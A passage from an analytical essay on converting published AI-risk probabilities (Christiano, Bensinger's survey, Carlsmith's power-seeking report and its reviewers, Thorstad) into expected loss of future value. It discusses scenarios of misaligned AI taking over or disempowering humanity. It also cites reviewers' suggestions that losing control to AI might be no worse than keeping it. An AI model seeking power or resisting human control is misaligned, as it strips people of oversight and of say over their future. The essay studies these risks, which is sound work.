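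Filan then asked whether this was the loss if alignment definitely failed, or the expected loss, allowing for the chance that it wouldn't. Christiano meant the expected loss. He said that if we definitely failed as badly as possible, the loss would be close to 100 per cent, though probably not quite as bad as a barren Earth. Without Filan's question, a listener could easily have thought Christiano expected misaligned AI to do fairly little harm. In 2018 he had guessed that an unaligned AI would recover about 25 per cent of the lost value, but that guess was not about the worst possible failure, so he may not have changed his mind.

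His estimate of 10 to 20 per cent includes outcomes that a probability of extinction would leave out. In his default scenario, humans gradually lose track of what is going on, like a rich person whose instructions never lead to anything. He thought there could instead be violent conflict if people resisted. Both outcomes count in proportion to the value they destroy, so nobody has to decide whether the gradual one is bad enough to be called a catastrophe.

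The estimate still leaves out a lot. Christiano also worried that AI would change how people work out what they want, and that they would end up content with a future they would once have rejected. He expected wars and other crises in a world sped up by AI, but wasn't sure they should count as AI risks. He compared this to asking whether nuclear war is a risk of the industrial revolution. Someone who counts those wars as AI risks could agree with Christiano about alignment and still report a much larger loss.

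It is also unclear what he was taking 20 per cent of. "20 per cent worse" sounds like a comparison with the future we would have if alignment succeeded. But Christiano also said that misalignment accounts for only a minority of the ways we will fall short of our potential, which suggests he was comparing it with that full potential. If a future with aligned AI would achieve half of humanity's potential, a future 20 per cent worse than that would lose another 10 per cent of the potential.

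The rise from 10 per cent to "10 or 20" is weak evidence that Christiano had become more worried, because his first number was so tentative. By 2023, when he published a longer list of his views, he was giving separate probabilities for several outcomes.

### A survey about drastic losses

In May 2021 Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He published the answers as *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*. Both questions asked how likely the future's overall value was to be "drastically less than it could have been", with a different cause given in each.

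| Reason for the loss | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity does not do enough technical AI safety research | 20% | about 30% |
| AI systems do not do what the people deploying them wanted | 30% | about 40% |

Bensinger's respondents gave probabilities of a large loss ranging from about 2 to 98 per cent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explains that converting these to expected losses also requires the average size of the loss, which Bensinger did not ask for.

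One respondent, who answered 20 per cent to both questions, explained that the wording was confusing. "Drastically less than it could have been" might describe either a future far better than the present that could have been drastically better still, or a world that was destroyed or so bad that its value was negative. The respondent would have given a higher probability for the first reading and a lower one for the second, and tried to choose a figure in between.

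Two people can give the same probability of catastrophe but expect to lose different shares of future value. Suppose one respondent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the world is destroyed, and a 20 per cent chance of a great future that achieves only a fifth of what it could have. She could answer 10 per cent or 30, depending on whether the second outcome counts as a catastrophe, so she says 20. Her expected loss is 10 + 16, or 26 per cent of future value. If a colleague also says 20 per cent but means a one-in-five chance of losing half the value, his expected loss is 10 per cent.

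Bensinger's question about safety research asked people to compare our future with that of an otherwise similar world that made a huge effort on AI safety. In that world, for instance, ten thousand top researchers might run on computers as emulated brains and complete 200 years of work well before anyone built AGI. He ruled out a comparison with a world where God handed us the perfect program. This benchmark is more precise than anything Christiano said about his, though one respondent pointed out that a world that cared so much about safety research would probably govern AI better too.

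He offered no such comparison for the question about what deployers wanted, and one respondent asked which worlds he had in mind. Another answered 50 per cent, but counted futures in which humanity never develops sufficiently advanced AI, because we might need it to get close to the best outcomes. On the most plausible narrow reading, this respondent would have answered about 15 per cent. This difference comes entirely from interpretation, and it is larger than the difference between the median answers to the two questions.

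A reader of the results wondered whether some of the highest answers were conditional, giving the chance of a drastic loss if AI turned out to be misaligned. Somebody replied that at least one person in the field sincerely held views that extreme. Filan cleared up the same confusion by asking Christiano a single question, but these answers were anonymous, so nobody can ask the respondents what they meant.

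### Surveys about events

Larger surveys usually ask about events. In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), giving each participant one of three similar questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause this, the second for the probability that it would happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI, and the third for the probability that AI advances would cause it within 100 years.

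This wording still requires respondents to make a moral judgment about which kinds of disempowerment are as severe as extinction. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 3 per cent chance of extinction and a 20 per cent chance that humanity ends up rich and comfortable but powerless. She should answer 3 per cent if she thinks the comfortable outcome is tolerable, and 23 per cent if she thinks it is nearly as bad as extinction. Readers who see only her answer cannot tell which judgment she made.

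The answers also depend on how the question describes the cause. In the 2022 version of the survey, the typical answer was twice as high for loss of control over AI as for AI in general, even though the general question covers any catastrophe caused by loss of control. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But if naming a more specific cause can double the typical answer, the survey is not measuring a settled opinion.

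Grace and colleagues also asked how positive or negative AI's overall impact on humanity would be in the long run, with "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" among the possibilities. This comes closer to asking about value, but an outcome in that category could destroy 60 per cent of the future's value or all of it. A question about the impact on humanity may also leave out the value of any successors.

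More recent surveys and forecasts have also concentrated on events:

- *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts about catastrophic harm over the next five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If things went on as usual, they thought, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing it.
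- Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put the same questions to the audience of a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before and after it, and matched the answers of 89 people. They asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or severe disempowerment if its development went ahead unimpeded.
- The forecasting platform Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent in March 2026, and AI accounted for about 3 points of it, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose figures have been updated since it first appeared.

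None of the three measured the share of future value lost, and we can't place their results on that scale without knowing much more. A disaster that killed a million people would easily meet the 272 experts' threshold, but would destroy almost none of the future's long-run value unless it led to something permanent. People could also lose control of the future without any deaths or a fall in GDP, and the loss of value might be enormous. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field looked instead for the causes of disagreement, and found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety.

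The outcome being estimated can also change when one author cites another. *The Economics of p(doom)* says that Ord put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at about one in six, with AI contributing 10 percentage points. Ord's figure was for existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes that humans survive.

### A vote on extinction and better futures

From 17 to 23 March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether it was better to put additional effort into reducing the chance of our extinction or into making the future better if we survive. Members voted on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The organisers' post, *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), defined "our" to mean all intelligent life that began on Earth, much as Bostrom defines humanity. Human extinction would therefore not count if the AI systems responsible went on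 to live good lives.

The definition surprised people who saw AI as the main extinction risk. MacAskill, a guest in the debate, warned about this in a note on the *Existential Choices Debate Week* page. He wrote that because an AI civilisation might last as long as it could, most AI safety work counted as improving the future, even when it aimed to stop AI from killing us all. He expected few people who understood the debate statement to agree with it. At least one voter deliberately ignored the definition.

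A commenter under the announcement guessed that a takeover by misaligned AI typically wouldn't kill basically all humans within 100 years, and wanted to know whether such a takeover still counted as extinction. The commenter then ranked possible futures from best to worst:

1. An enlightened human society that shares the commenter's moral views.
2. Human control, with power about as democratic as it is now.
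3. A human dictator.
4. Human extinction, with other primates surviving and perhaps evolving a civilisation.
5. The destruction of all life on Earth, with aliens possibly using our part of space.
6. Takeover by misaligned AI.
7. The destruction of all life on Earth, with no aliens to replace us.
8. Various futures of extreme suffering.

The commenter compares how much value would be lost in different outcomes, but doesn't put numbers on the losses. They rank AI takeover as worse than the end of all life on Earth, because they give aliens about a 50 per cent chance of settling most of our region of space and expect aliens to share more of the commenter's preferences than the AI systems would. Asking only for the commenter's probability of extinction would reveal very little about what they feared.

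The Forum's own round-up, *EA Forum update (June 2025)*, mentions the debate but doesn't give the result of the vote. Even an exact tally would not show how much value the voters expected AI to destroy, because the statement was about where additional effort would do the most good. Someone who thought bad futures were a far greater problem than extinction could still vote for work on extinction if she saw no practical way to improve the future.

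### How much weight the numbers can bear

Only Christiano's two figures are estimates of expected loss from misaligned AI. They are not independent, because both are his and he admitted to anchoring on his earlier answers. MacAskill and Trammell have also given numbers for future value, but mainly to compare survival with flourishing.

Bensinger's survey has more respondents, but they came from a small group of organisations. He wrote to researchers at MIRI and people who had recently left OpenAI, and asked contacts at five other organisations to pass the survey on. No respondent gave DeepMind as their affiliation. About 73 people didn't reply, and their answers could have changed the results a lot. On the question about safety research, the mean for the whole group would have been about 18 per cent if the people who didn't reply had averaged 10 per cent, and about 42 per cent if they had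 averaged 50.

In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80 per cent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10 per cent chance of a permanent and drastic loss of value from unsolved technical problems. When he asked a similar question in 2021, only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents gave a figure above 10 per cent. He thought opinion had probably shifted, but he also came to doubt his original claim.

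These figures are good evidence that several informed people took a large loss of future value seriously before AI became a public concern, but they don't show that experts expect AI to destroy 10, 20 or 30 per cent of that value. Showing that would require asking a much broader group how likely each outcome is and how much of a stated benchmark it would destroy.

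## Can a published probability of extinction or takeover be converted into value lost?

Anyone who wants existing estimates of AI risk on the scale of value lost has to convert the probabilities that forecasters did publish. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the estimate into outcomes that exclude each other.
2. Decide what share of a stated benchmark each outcome would retain.
3. Multiply each outcome's probability by the share of value it loses, and add up the results.
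4. Repeat the calculation with other plausible retained values.

The conversion is simple arithmetic, but forecasters rarely publish retained values, so whoever does it has to guess them. The fourth step shows how much the guesses matter. The examples here use the future without any of the catastrophes in question as the benchmark. The conversion gives an expected fraction lost, which may differ from the fraction of expected value lost.

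If a forecaster gives only a probability of extinction, we can work out only her minimum expected loss. If she says 5 per cent and extinction destroys all future value, she expects to lose at least 5 per cent of it. To estimate the rest, we need her probability of a takeover that people survive. We could borrow Greenblatt's guess that about a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, and assume that AI would cause extinction only by taking over. Her 5 per cent then implies about a 20 per cent chance of takeover, including about a 15 per cent chance of one that people survive. Her expected loss would be between about 5 and 20 per cent, depending on how much value remains when people survive. But this estimate relies on Greenblatt's guess, which she might not share.

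### Christiano's figures from 2023

Christiano's estimates are easier to convert than most, because in April 2023 he published separate probabilities for several bad outcomes. He gave a 46 per cent chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of someone building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. That total consists of a 22 per cent chance of AI takeover, a 9 per cent "additional extinction probability" from things like more destructive wars, and a 15 per cent chance of some other failure, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments. The retained values in this table are invented.

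| Outcome | Probability | Loss if nothing is retained | Loss if takeover keeps 20% and other failures keep 50% | Loss if takeover keeps 90% and other failures keep 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 22 | 17.6 | 2.2 |
| Additional extinction | 9% | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Other irreversible failure | 15% | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Total | 46% | 46% | 34.1% | 18.7% |

The same probabilities can therefore mean a loss of nearly half the future's value or less than a fifth. But the last column doesn't fairly represent Christiano's own view, because he would hardly say that humanity had irreversibly messed up its future if takeover kept 90 per cent of the value. A reader who enters 90 per cent is combining his probabilities with her own opinion of AI successors, which is reasonable as long as she doesn't report the result as his.

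We can get closer to his view by using his 2018 guess that an unaligned AI would recover about 25 per cent of the lost value. Takeover then contributes 16.5 percentage points (22 × 0.75), which is within the 10 to 20 per cent he gave in 2021 when asked directly for the expected loss from failing to align AI. The match is mildly encouraging for the method, but it could easily be luck, because the guesses are years apart and takeover is not quite the same as a failure of alignment.

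The 34.1 per cent figure is accurate to "about a third" at best. Christiano told readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said that he might answer 50 per cent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after. Only one of his figures, the 15 per cent chance that AI systems built by humans take over, had much to do with his job, and he advised people not to defer even to that one.

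Christiano calls the 9 per cent extinction when he adds up the total, but it comes from his estimate that *most* humans die. He put the probability of that at 20 per cent within ten years of powerful AI, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that survivors might still be able to recover after an extraordinary number of deaths. If civilisation recovered fully in half of the cases behind the 9 per cent, the middle estimate would fall from 34.1 per cent to 29.6. Christiano counts all 9 points as irreversible, so he may have expected no recovery, but he doesn't say so.

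An estimate of only the loss caused by AI should also exclude part of the 9 per cent, because Christiano doesn't attribute every death in a world sped up by AI to AI itself. He doesn't say how large that part is.

The conversion also assigns no loss to the remaining 54 per cent. One reader objected to Christiano's list on these grounds, noting that an immortal dictator might rule for a thousand years before things went well again. That future is neither good nor irreversibly ruined, but if civilisation has a million years ahead of it, a thousand-year regime would add almost nothing to the value lost.

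### When two forecasters change places

The share of future value we assume remains after a takeover can also change which of two forecasters looks more worried. Forecaster X gives a 20 per cent chance of takeover and a 2 per cent chance of extinction from other causes. Forecaster Y gives 5 per cent for takeover and 10 per cent for extinction. We assume that extinction leaves no value.

| Share of value that takeover keeps | X's expected loss | Y's expected loss |
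|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 + 2 = 20% | 4.5 + 10 = 14.5% |
| 47% | 10.6 + 2 = about 12.6% | 2.65 + 10 = about 12.7% |
| 80% | 4 + 2 = 6% | 1 + 10 = 11% |

To find where the order flips, let *r* be the share that takeover keeps and set the two losses equal:

20(1 − *r*) + 2 = 5(1 − *r*) + 10

This gives 15(1 − *r*) = 8, so *r* is about 47 per cent. Greenblatt's range for AI systems that seize power is 10 to 30 per cent, well below that, so on his estimate X expects the greater loss. If AI successors would keep three-quarters of the value, Y expects the greater loss, even though both forecasters' probabilities are the same as before.

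The crossing point also depends on how much value remains after extinction. If extinction keeps 75 per cent of the value because other civilisations might replace us, the 8 in the equation becomes 2, and the order reverses only when takeover keeps more than about 87 per cent.

If X gave the higher probability for both outcomes, X's expected loss would be higher for any retained values below 100 per cent. This is worth checking first, because we could then rank the two forecasters without settling what a world run by AI is worth.

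### What a threshold leaves open

Many estimates give the chance of a loss above some threshold, without saying which outcomes would cause it. Suppose a forecaster says there is a 20 per cent chance of losing at least half of the future's value. Suppose also that no outcome loses more than everything, and none is better than the benchmark. Her expected loss is

0.20 × (average loss in the bad cases) + 0.80 × (average loss in all the others)

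In the bad cases the average loss is at least 50 per cent and at most 100. In the others it is at least zero and always less than 50. The lowest possible total is therefore 0.20 × 50 + 0.80 × 0, or 10 per cent. The highest is 0.20 × 100 + 0.80 × 50, or 60 per cent, which the true figure can approach but never quite reach. For a probability *p* of losing at least a share *t*, the same reasoning gives

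*pt* ≤ expected loss < *p* + (1 − *p*)*t*

The expected loss could be high mainly because of the 80 per cent of cases that nobody would call a catastrophe. If each of them loses 40 per cent of the value, they add 32 percentage points to the expected loss, more than the 20 points the catastrophes would add if each one destroyed all the value.

When the threshold is a loss of half of future value, the bounds on expected loss are 50 percentage points apart, whatever the probability is. A forecaster who puts the chance of losing half or more at zero could still have an expected loss of nearly 50 per cent. A higher threshold can widen the gap. With a threshold of 90 per cent and the same 20 per cent probability, the bounds are 18 and 92 per cent, because even losses just under 90 per cent now fall below the threshold.

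These extremes are unlikely, and a few more questions would rule them out. Suppose the forecaster splits her 20 per cent into a 15 per cent chance of losing at least nine-tenths of the value and a 5 per cent chance of losing between half and nine-tenths. She adds a 10 per cent chance of losing between a tenth and a half, which leaves 70 per cent for smaller losses or none. Her expected loss must then be between 17 and 31.5 per cent. This range is fairly useful, and she can reach it without naming an exact retained value for any outcome. But if she thinks some futures are much worse than extinction, the upper bounds no longer hold.

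### The conversion step in Carlsmith's report

One well-known estimate of AI risk already contains a conversion from event to value. Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he first made public in April 2021, breaks the danger into six premises about the period up to 2070. He gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how to gain power (65 per cent).
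2. There are strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
3. It is much harder to build safe ones than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy (40 per cent).
4. Some of them do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage (65 per cent).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40 per cent).
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

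The probabilities of the first five premises multiply to 5.4 per cent, and the sixth lowers this to about 5.1. Carlsmith rounded this to 5, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He regards estimates built from the premises as lower bounds, because a catastrophe could happen without all six being true. These estimates also leave out dangers such as AI giving too much power to the wrong people.

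The first five of Carlsmith's premises are about what will happen, and the sixth is about how bad it would be. He loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take. His 95 per cent for the sixth premise is therefore the probability that disempowerment would cause a drastic loss, not the share of value it would destroy. Someone certain that every AI takeover would destroy exactly 60 per cent of the future's value could assign the premise 100 per cent.

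If "drastically" means by at least half, a 95 per cent chance of a drastic loss implies an average loss of between 47.5 and 97.5 per cent once disempowerment has happened. Multiplying by the 5.4 per cent chance of disempowerment gives an expected loss of about 2.6 to 5.3 per cent of future value. This range is narrow compared with the one for a bare threshold estimate, because Carlsmith states the chance of the event separately and the benchmark excludes everything else that might go wrong.

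Shortening the argument can easily hide the value judgment. In an appendix, Carlsmith tries a version with three premises, the last of which gives a 20 per cent chance that AI systems disempower humans "at a scale that constitutes existential catastrophe". That version doesn't show how much of the other 80 per cent is humans keeping control and how much is humans losing it without great harm. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which restates a later form of the argument, keeps the value judgment as a separate last step, labelled "Catastrophe".

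Carlsmith admits that he hadn't thought about this premise very much. He gives the high figure mainly because he doesn't expect intelligent systems to converge on good goals just because the goals are good. He points out that an AI programmed to lose at chess doesn't come to see winning as right as it gets smarter. He thinks sharing power with AI may ultimately be the right path for humanity, but he wants people to choose it knowingly, and the premise covers only unintended disempowerment.

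### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Carlsmith worked, asked outside experts to review a draft. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains twelve of the responses. In October 2023, Carlsmith added forecasts from 21 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions. Below are the answers of the nine reviewers who gave a usable figure for the last premise, followed by those of the superforecasters.

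| Reviewer | Chance that disempowerment is a catastrophe | Overall chance of catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 50% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 70% | 2% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 75% | 0.4% |
| Christian Tarsney | 80% | 3.5% |
| Ben Levinstein | 90% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 95% | 30% |
| Neel Nanda | 98% | 9% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 98% | 65% |
| David Thorstad | 98% | 0.00002% |
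| Superforecasters (median) | 40% | 1% |

Of the other three, Nate Soares gave one probability for several premises combined, David Wallace gave no figure for the last premise, and an anonymous computer scientist put the last premise far below 0.1 per cent but may have misread it.

Kokotajlo and Thorstad agree exactly about the last premise, yet Kokotajlo's overall estimate is more than three million times Thorstad's. Almost all of that difference comes from disagreement about whether the events will happen. The same is true of most of the table, though less dramatically. If we keep Carlsmith's first five premises and change only the sixth, Aschenbrenner's 50 per cent lowers the result from 5.1 per cent to 2.7, and the superforecasters' 40 per cent lowers it to 2.2. A factor of two matters, but it is small compared with the disagreement over whether AI will disempower anyone. Forecasters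 who give similar answers to a yes-or-no question about catastrophe could still disagree more widely about how much value would survive.

Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, gives two reasons for his 50 per cent figure. First, he thinks people would fight hard against an AI with terrible goals and would probably win, so the systems that end up in charge are likely to be only slightly misaligned. For example, one might maximise GDP, properly understood, and neglect opera. He compares the typical result to being governed by a party you didn't vote for. Second, an AI might have better values than ours. Evolution was a crude process and still produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, so he sees no strong reason to expect less of AI training.

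Carlsmith replied that in most of these scenarios people would have wanted to stop the takeover but couldn't, which removes the reason to expect mild misalignment. He also doubted that GDP would stay connected to human welfare once something very powerful was maximising it, and asked whether a system trained to maximise clicks on a website would end up with anything like human morality. That question is a good reply to someone who relies on the training process alone, though developers do try to train for more than clicks.

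In his answers to the *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel suggests that competition might push digital minds towards the same traits whether or not anyone solves alignment. If so, accidental disempowerment would change the long-run future less than it seems. He also imagines a system that governs like a benign dictator, good in most ways but unwilling to give up power. He thinks humans who stayed in control might enslave AI systems or create ones that suffer, in which case losing control by accident could be better than keeping it. Tarsney raises a related possibility, that humans should have given AI systems power but didn't.

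Carlsmith gave the superforecasters' 40 per cent less weight than he might have given their other answers. He said the last premise is substantially a matter of ethics, so he was less inclined to defer to people whose skill is in predicting events. This seems right to me as a general rule for conversions. A good forecasting record is a reason to trust someone's probability of takeover, but little reason to trust their figure for retained value.

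### Where the event stops and the judgment starts

Garfinkel wasn't sure whether his benign dictator would count as disempowerment if the typical person had about as much freedom as today. Carlsmith was inclined to say no, provided humans could still direct plenty of resources as they wished. Excluding such cases makes the last premise more likely to be true, because it removes one of the better outcomes, but it also makes disempowerment itself less likely. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of disempowerment and that a fifth of the cases are benign. If she counts the benign cases as disempowerment, she can give 10 per cent for disempowerment and 80 per cent for catastrophe given disempowerment. If she excludes them, the figures are 8 per cent and 100 per cent. Both pairs give an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, but combining the 8 per cent from the second with the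 80 per cent from the first gives an incorrect 6.4 per cent.

Aschenbrenner may have discounted twice for the possibility that disempowerment would not be catastrophic. He put the chance of disempowerment at 20 per cent and explained that he was mostly counting catastrophic disempowerment. At the next step, he halved the result because disempowerment might not be catastrophic. Without the halving, his overall estimate would be about 1 per cent instead of 0.5. He may have used the first step to exclude mild misalignment and the second to allow for AI with better values than ours, in which case he counted nothing twice. He wrote that his views fitted the framework less well from this point on.

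### Adding and multiplying the wrong things

Christiano's estimates of 22 per cent for takeover and 20 per cent for most humans dying overlap, because 11 of those 20 points are deaths caused by takeover. The chance that at least one of the two happens is therefore 31 per cent, not 42. Adding his 15 per cent for other failures brings the total to 46 per cent. Simply summing the three estimates would give 57 per cent, because it counts the takeover deaths twice.

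Successive losses can be added only if each is a share of the original value. If a war destroys 20 per cent of the future's value and a later dictatorship destroys 20 per cent of what is left, 64 per cent remains (0.80 × 0.80), so the total loss is 36 per cent, not 40. The error from adding is trivial when the losses are small, but two successive losses of 60 per cent leave 16 per cent of the value, and adding them would give an impossible loss of 120 per cent.

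These cases are easy to confuse when the losses are probabilities. Christiano's 22 per cent consists of a 15 per cent chance that AI systems built by humans take over and a 7 per cent chance that they don't but that smarter systems built by AI take over later. The 7 per cent already includes the condition that the first systems don't take over, so the two figures can be added. If he had meant a 7 per cent chance *given* that the first systems don't take over, the second part would be 7 per cent of the remaining 85 per cent, or about 6 per cent, and the total would be about 21 per cent.

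Multiplying probabilities can instead make the estimate too low. It works for Carlsmith's premises because each probability assumes the earlier premises are true. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* restates the premises as unconditional claims, which is fine for a verbal argument, but multiplying their unconditional probabilities would be a mistake. On Carlsmith's numbers, the chance of reaching the trillion-dollar damage is 13.5 per cent, and the chance of reaching disempowerment is 5.4 per cent. Multiplying those two figures gives 0.7 per cent because it counts the first four premises twice.

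Multiplying a long chain of probabilities can give too low a result if people are reluctant to write down numbers close to 100 per cent. Bensinger suspected something like this when he commented on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He thought a final figure near 5 per cent expressed far too much confidence that things would be fine. Carlsmith replied that estimating the conclusion directly has its own danger, since it can hide how many things must go wrong. He was also unsure of his numbers, and his low and high guesses in the draft were 0.1 and 40 per cent. Kokotajlo, who shared the worry about long chains, gave an overall estimate of 65 per cent, although his own six answers multiply to about 44. Converting the probability of a takeover into value lost adds one more multiplication, by the share of value the takeover would destroy. Someone who believes it would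 destroy practically everything, but writes 80 per cent because 99 feels immodest, lowers her estimate by about a fifth.

Group estimates need even more care. The superforecasters' median answers to the six premises multiply to about 0.2 per cent, yet their median answer for the overall chance of catastrophe was 1 per cent. Each forecaster may still have been consistent, because the medians for different premises can come from different people. Multiplying averages can mislead in the same way. If one forecaster puts takeover at 40 per cent and thinks it would destroy a tenth of future value, and another puts it at 4 per cent and thinks it would destroy nine-tenths, their expected losses are 4 and 3.6 per cent. Averaging their answers first gives a 22 per cent chance of losing half the value, an expected loss of 11 per cent, which is about three times either forecaster's own figure.

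## Does ten per cent of future value mean the same to two forecasters?

Two forecasters who each expect AI to destroy 10 per cent of future value may have different totals in mind. One may expect humanity to last a few more centuries, and the other a billion years. They may also disagree about what makes a future good, or whether the future is good at all. Telling both to measure the loss against a future without a catastrophe doesn't help much, because each has to imagine that future for herself.

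### Ten per cent of how long a future?

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses a simple model that he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk, r, of an extinction that leaves nothing of value. If we knew that humanity would get through this century, we would count this century in full, the next with probability 1 − r, the one after that with probability (1 − r)<sup>2</sup>, and so on:

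v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)<sup>2</sup>v + … = v/r

This future is worth five centuries if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and a hundred if the risk is 1 per cent. The expected loss from the present century's risk is one century in both cases, since 20 per cent of five and 1 per cent of a hundred are both one. Any other constant risk gives the same answer, because the risk r multiplied by the future's value v/r is always v, the value of one century.

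A pessimist who reports a loss of 20 per cent and an optimist who reports 1 per cent could expect to lose the same amount of value. Halving this century's risk would save half a century's value for either of them. Cutting it by one percentage point would save a whole century's value for the optimist but only a twentieth of that for the pessimist. Thorstad concludes that pessimism about existential risk weakens the case for treating existential risk as overwhelmingly important, because pessimists expect the future to hold less value.

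The comparison gets stranger if later centuries are better than earlier ones. Suppose value grows steadily, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first. A forecaster who assumes a constant risk of 20 per cent per century then expects to lose the equivalent of five present-day centuries, while one who assumes 0.2 per cent expects to lose 500, a hundred times as much.

But the risk may not be constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations might pass through a "time of perils" after they invent dangerous technologies, and become much safer if they survive it. The next table uses Thorstad's formula for this case, with a risk per century of 20 per cent during the dangerous period and 0.01 per cent afterwards.

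| Length of the dangerous period, including this century | Worth of the future if we get through this century | Cost of this century's 20 per cent risk |
|---|---|---|
| For ever | 5 centuries | 1 century |
| 50 centuries | 5.2 centuries | 1 century |
| 20 centuries | 149 centuries | 30 centuries |
| 2 centuries | 8,001 centuries | 1,600 centuries |

If four forecasters each believed a different row of this table, they would all report a loss of 20 per cent. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, Thorstad illustrates the long and short periods with a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, she should try hard to survive it, because she can probably look forward to a long life afterwards. If it lasts for a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

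Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough or soon enough. He isn't convinced that humanity will become much wiser, or that richer societies will spend enough on safety. Settling other planets would protect us mainly against natural disasters such as asteroids, and Ord puts all natural existential risk at only one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for all existential risk. For lack of space, Thorstad does not discuss whether AI could itself end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority that can manage the other risks, though that possibility matters a great deal for estimates of AI risk.

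*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that the danger from superintelligent AI may largely disappear if we survive its arrival, and that a benign system might then protect us from everything else. The reply suggests a 5 or 10 per cent chance that something will ensure our long-term survival, but acknowledges that this is a subjective judgment.

Even a 10 per cent chance that the risk will later fall can account for almost all of the value a forecaster expects to lose. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that the risk will stay at 20 per cent for ever, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will fall to 0.01 per cent after two centuries. Her expected future is worth about 805 centuries (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 8,001), so she expects to lose about 161 centuries to this century's risk. If she were sure the risk would stay at 20 per cent, she would expect to lose only one.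 To tell how much value another person expects to lose, we therefore need to know both her percentage and what she thinks will happen to the risk after this century.

### Fussy and easygoing views

Forecasters who expect the same events can still disagree about how valuable those events would be. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if very few of the futures we might reach without deliberately aiming for the best one would be even half as valuable as the best feasible future. They call a view "easygoing" if many of those futures would be.

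Suppose two forecasters agree that there is a 10 per cent chance that AI systems will confine humanity to the Milky Way, and that humans would otherwise build equally happy societies in every galaxy they could reach. The first forecaster thinks value grows in proportion to resources, so a happy civilisation confined to the Milky Way would keep only one part in 20 billion of the possible value. This forecaster expects to lose 10 per cent of future value from the risk of confinement. The second expects to lose almost nothing, because if value has a low ceiling, the same civilisation would keep perhaps nearly all of it.

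If the easygoing forecaster also reports a 10 per cent loss, she probably means something most people would call a disaster, such as extinction or lasting misery, whereas the fussy forecaster's 10 per cent could come entirely from futures that are wonderful but too small.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think most plausible views are fussy. If value grows in proportion to resources, a near-best future must use most of the resources within reach and use them in almost exactly the right way. The best experiences may be far better than merely good ones. Dostoevsky wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the happiness connected with his epilepsy. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect he was exaggerating, but they also cite a survey in which over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

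A view that puts a ceiling on value can still be fussy rather than easygoing. Suppose the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of other civilisations. Anything we do then changes the universe's total value only slightly, and a smooth curve of value against resources is almost straight over such a short stretch. The value we add is therefore roughly proportional to the resources we use, which makes the view as fussy as one without a ceiling.

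The ceiling could apply only to the difference that humanity makes. The view is then easygoing if the ceiling is low and we subtract the bad from the good before applying it. But suppose happiness elsewhere exactly balances a million galaxies of misery, so that the future is worth no more than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then, oddly, make the whole future nearly as good as possible.

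This is a strong objection to one kind of easygoing view. Still, someone might be surer that a hundred billion wonderfully happy people would be most of what we could hope for than of any general theory of how to add up value. She could reasonably keep that belief and wait for a better theory.

### Five things that must all go well

Moorhouse and MacAskill also offer a toy model of why great futures might be rare. In the model, the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, which might include how happy people are, how free they are, and how well they treat digital minds. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so it averages one half, and the product averages (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or about 3 per cent of the maximum. Even a future better than three-quarters of the others is worth only about 3.4 per cent.

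The maximum in this model is a future in which every factor equals 1, and that practically never happens. The best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile, is worth about 64 per cent of the maximum. If we use the best feasible future as the benchmark instead, the average future is worth about 5 per cent of it.

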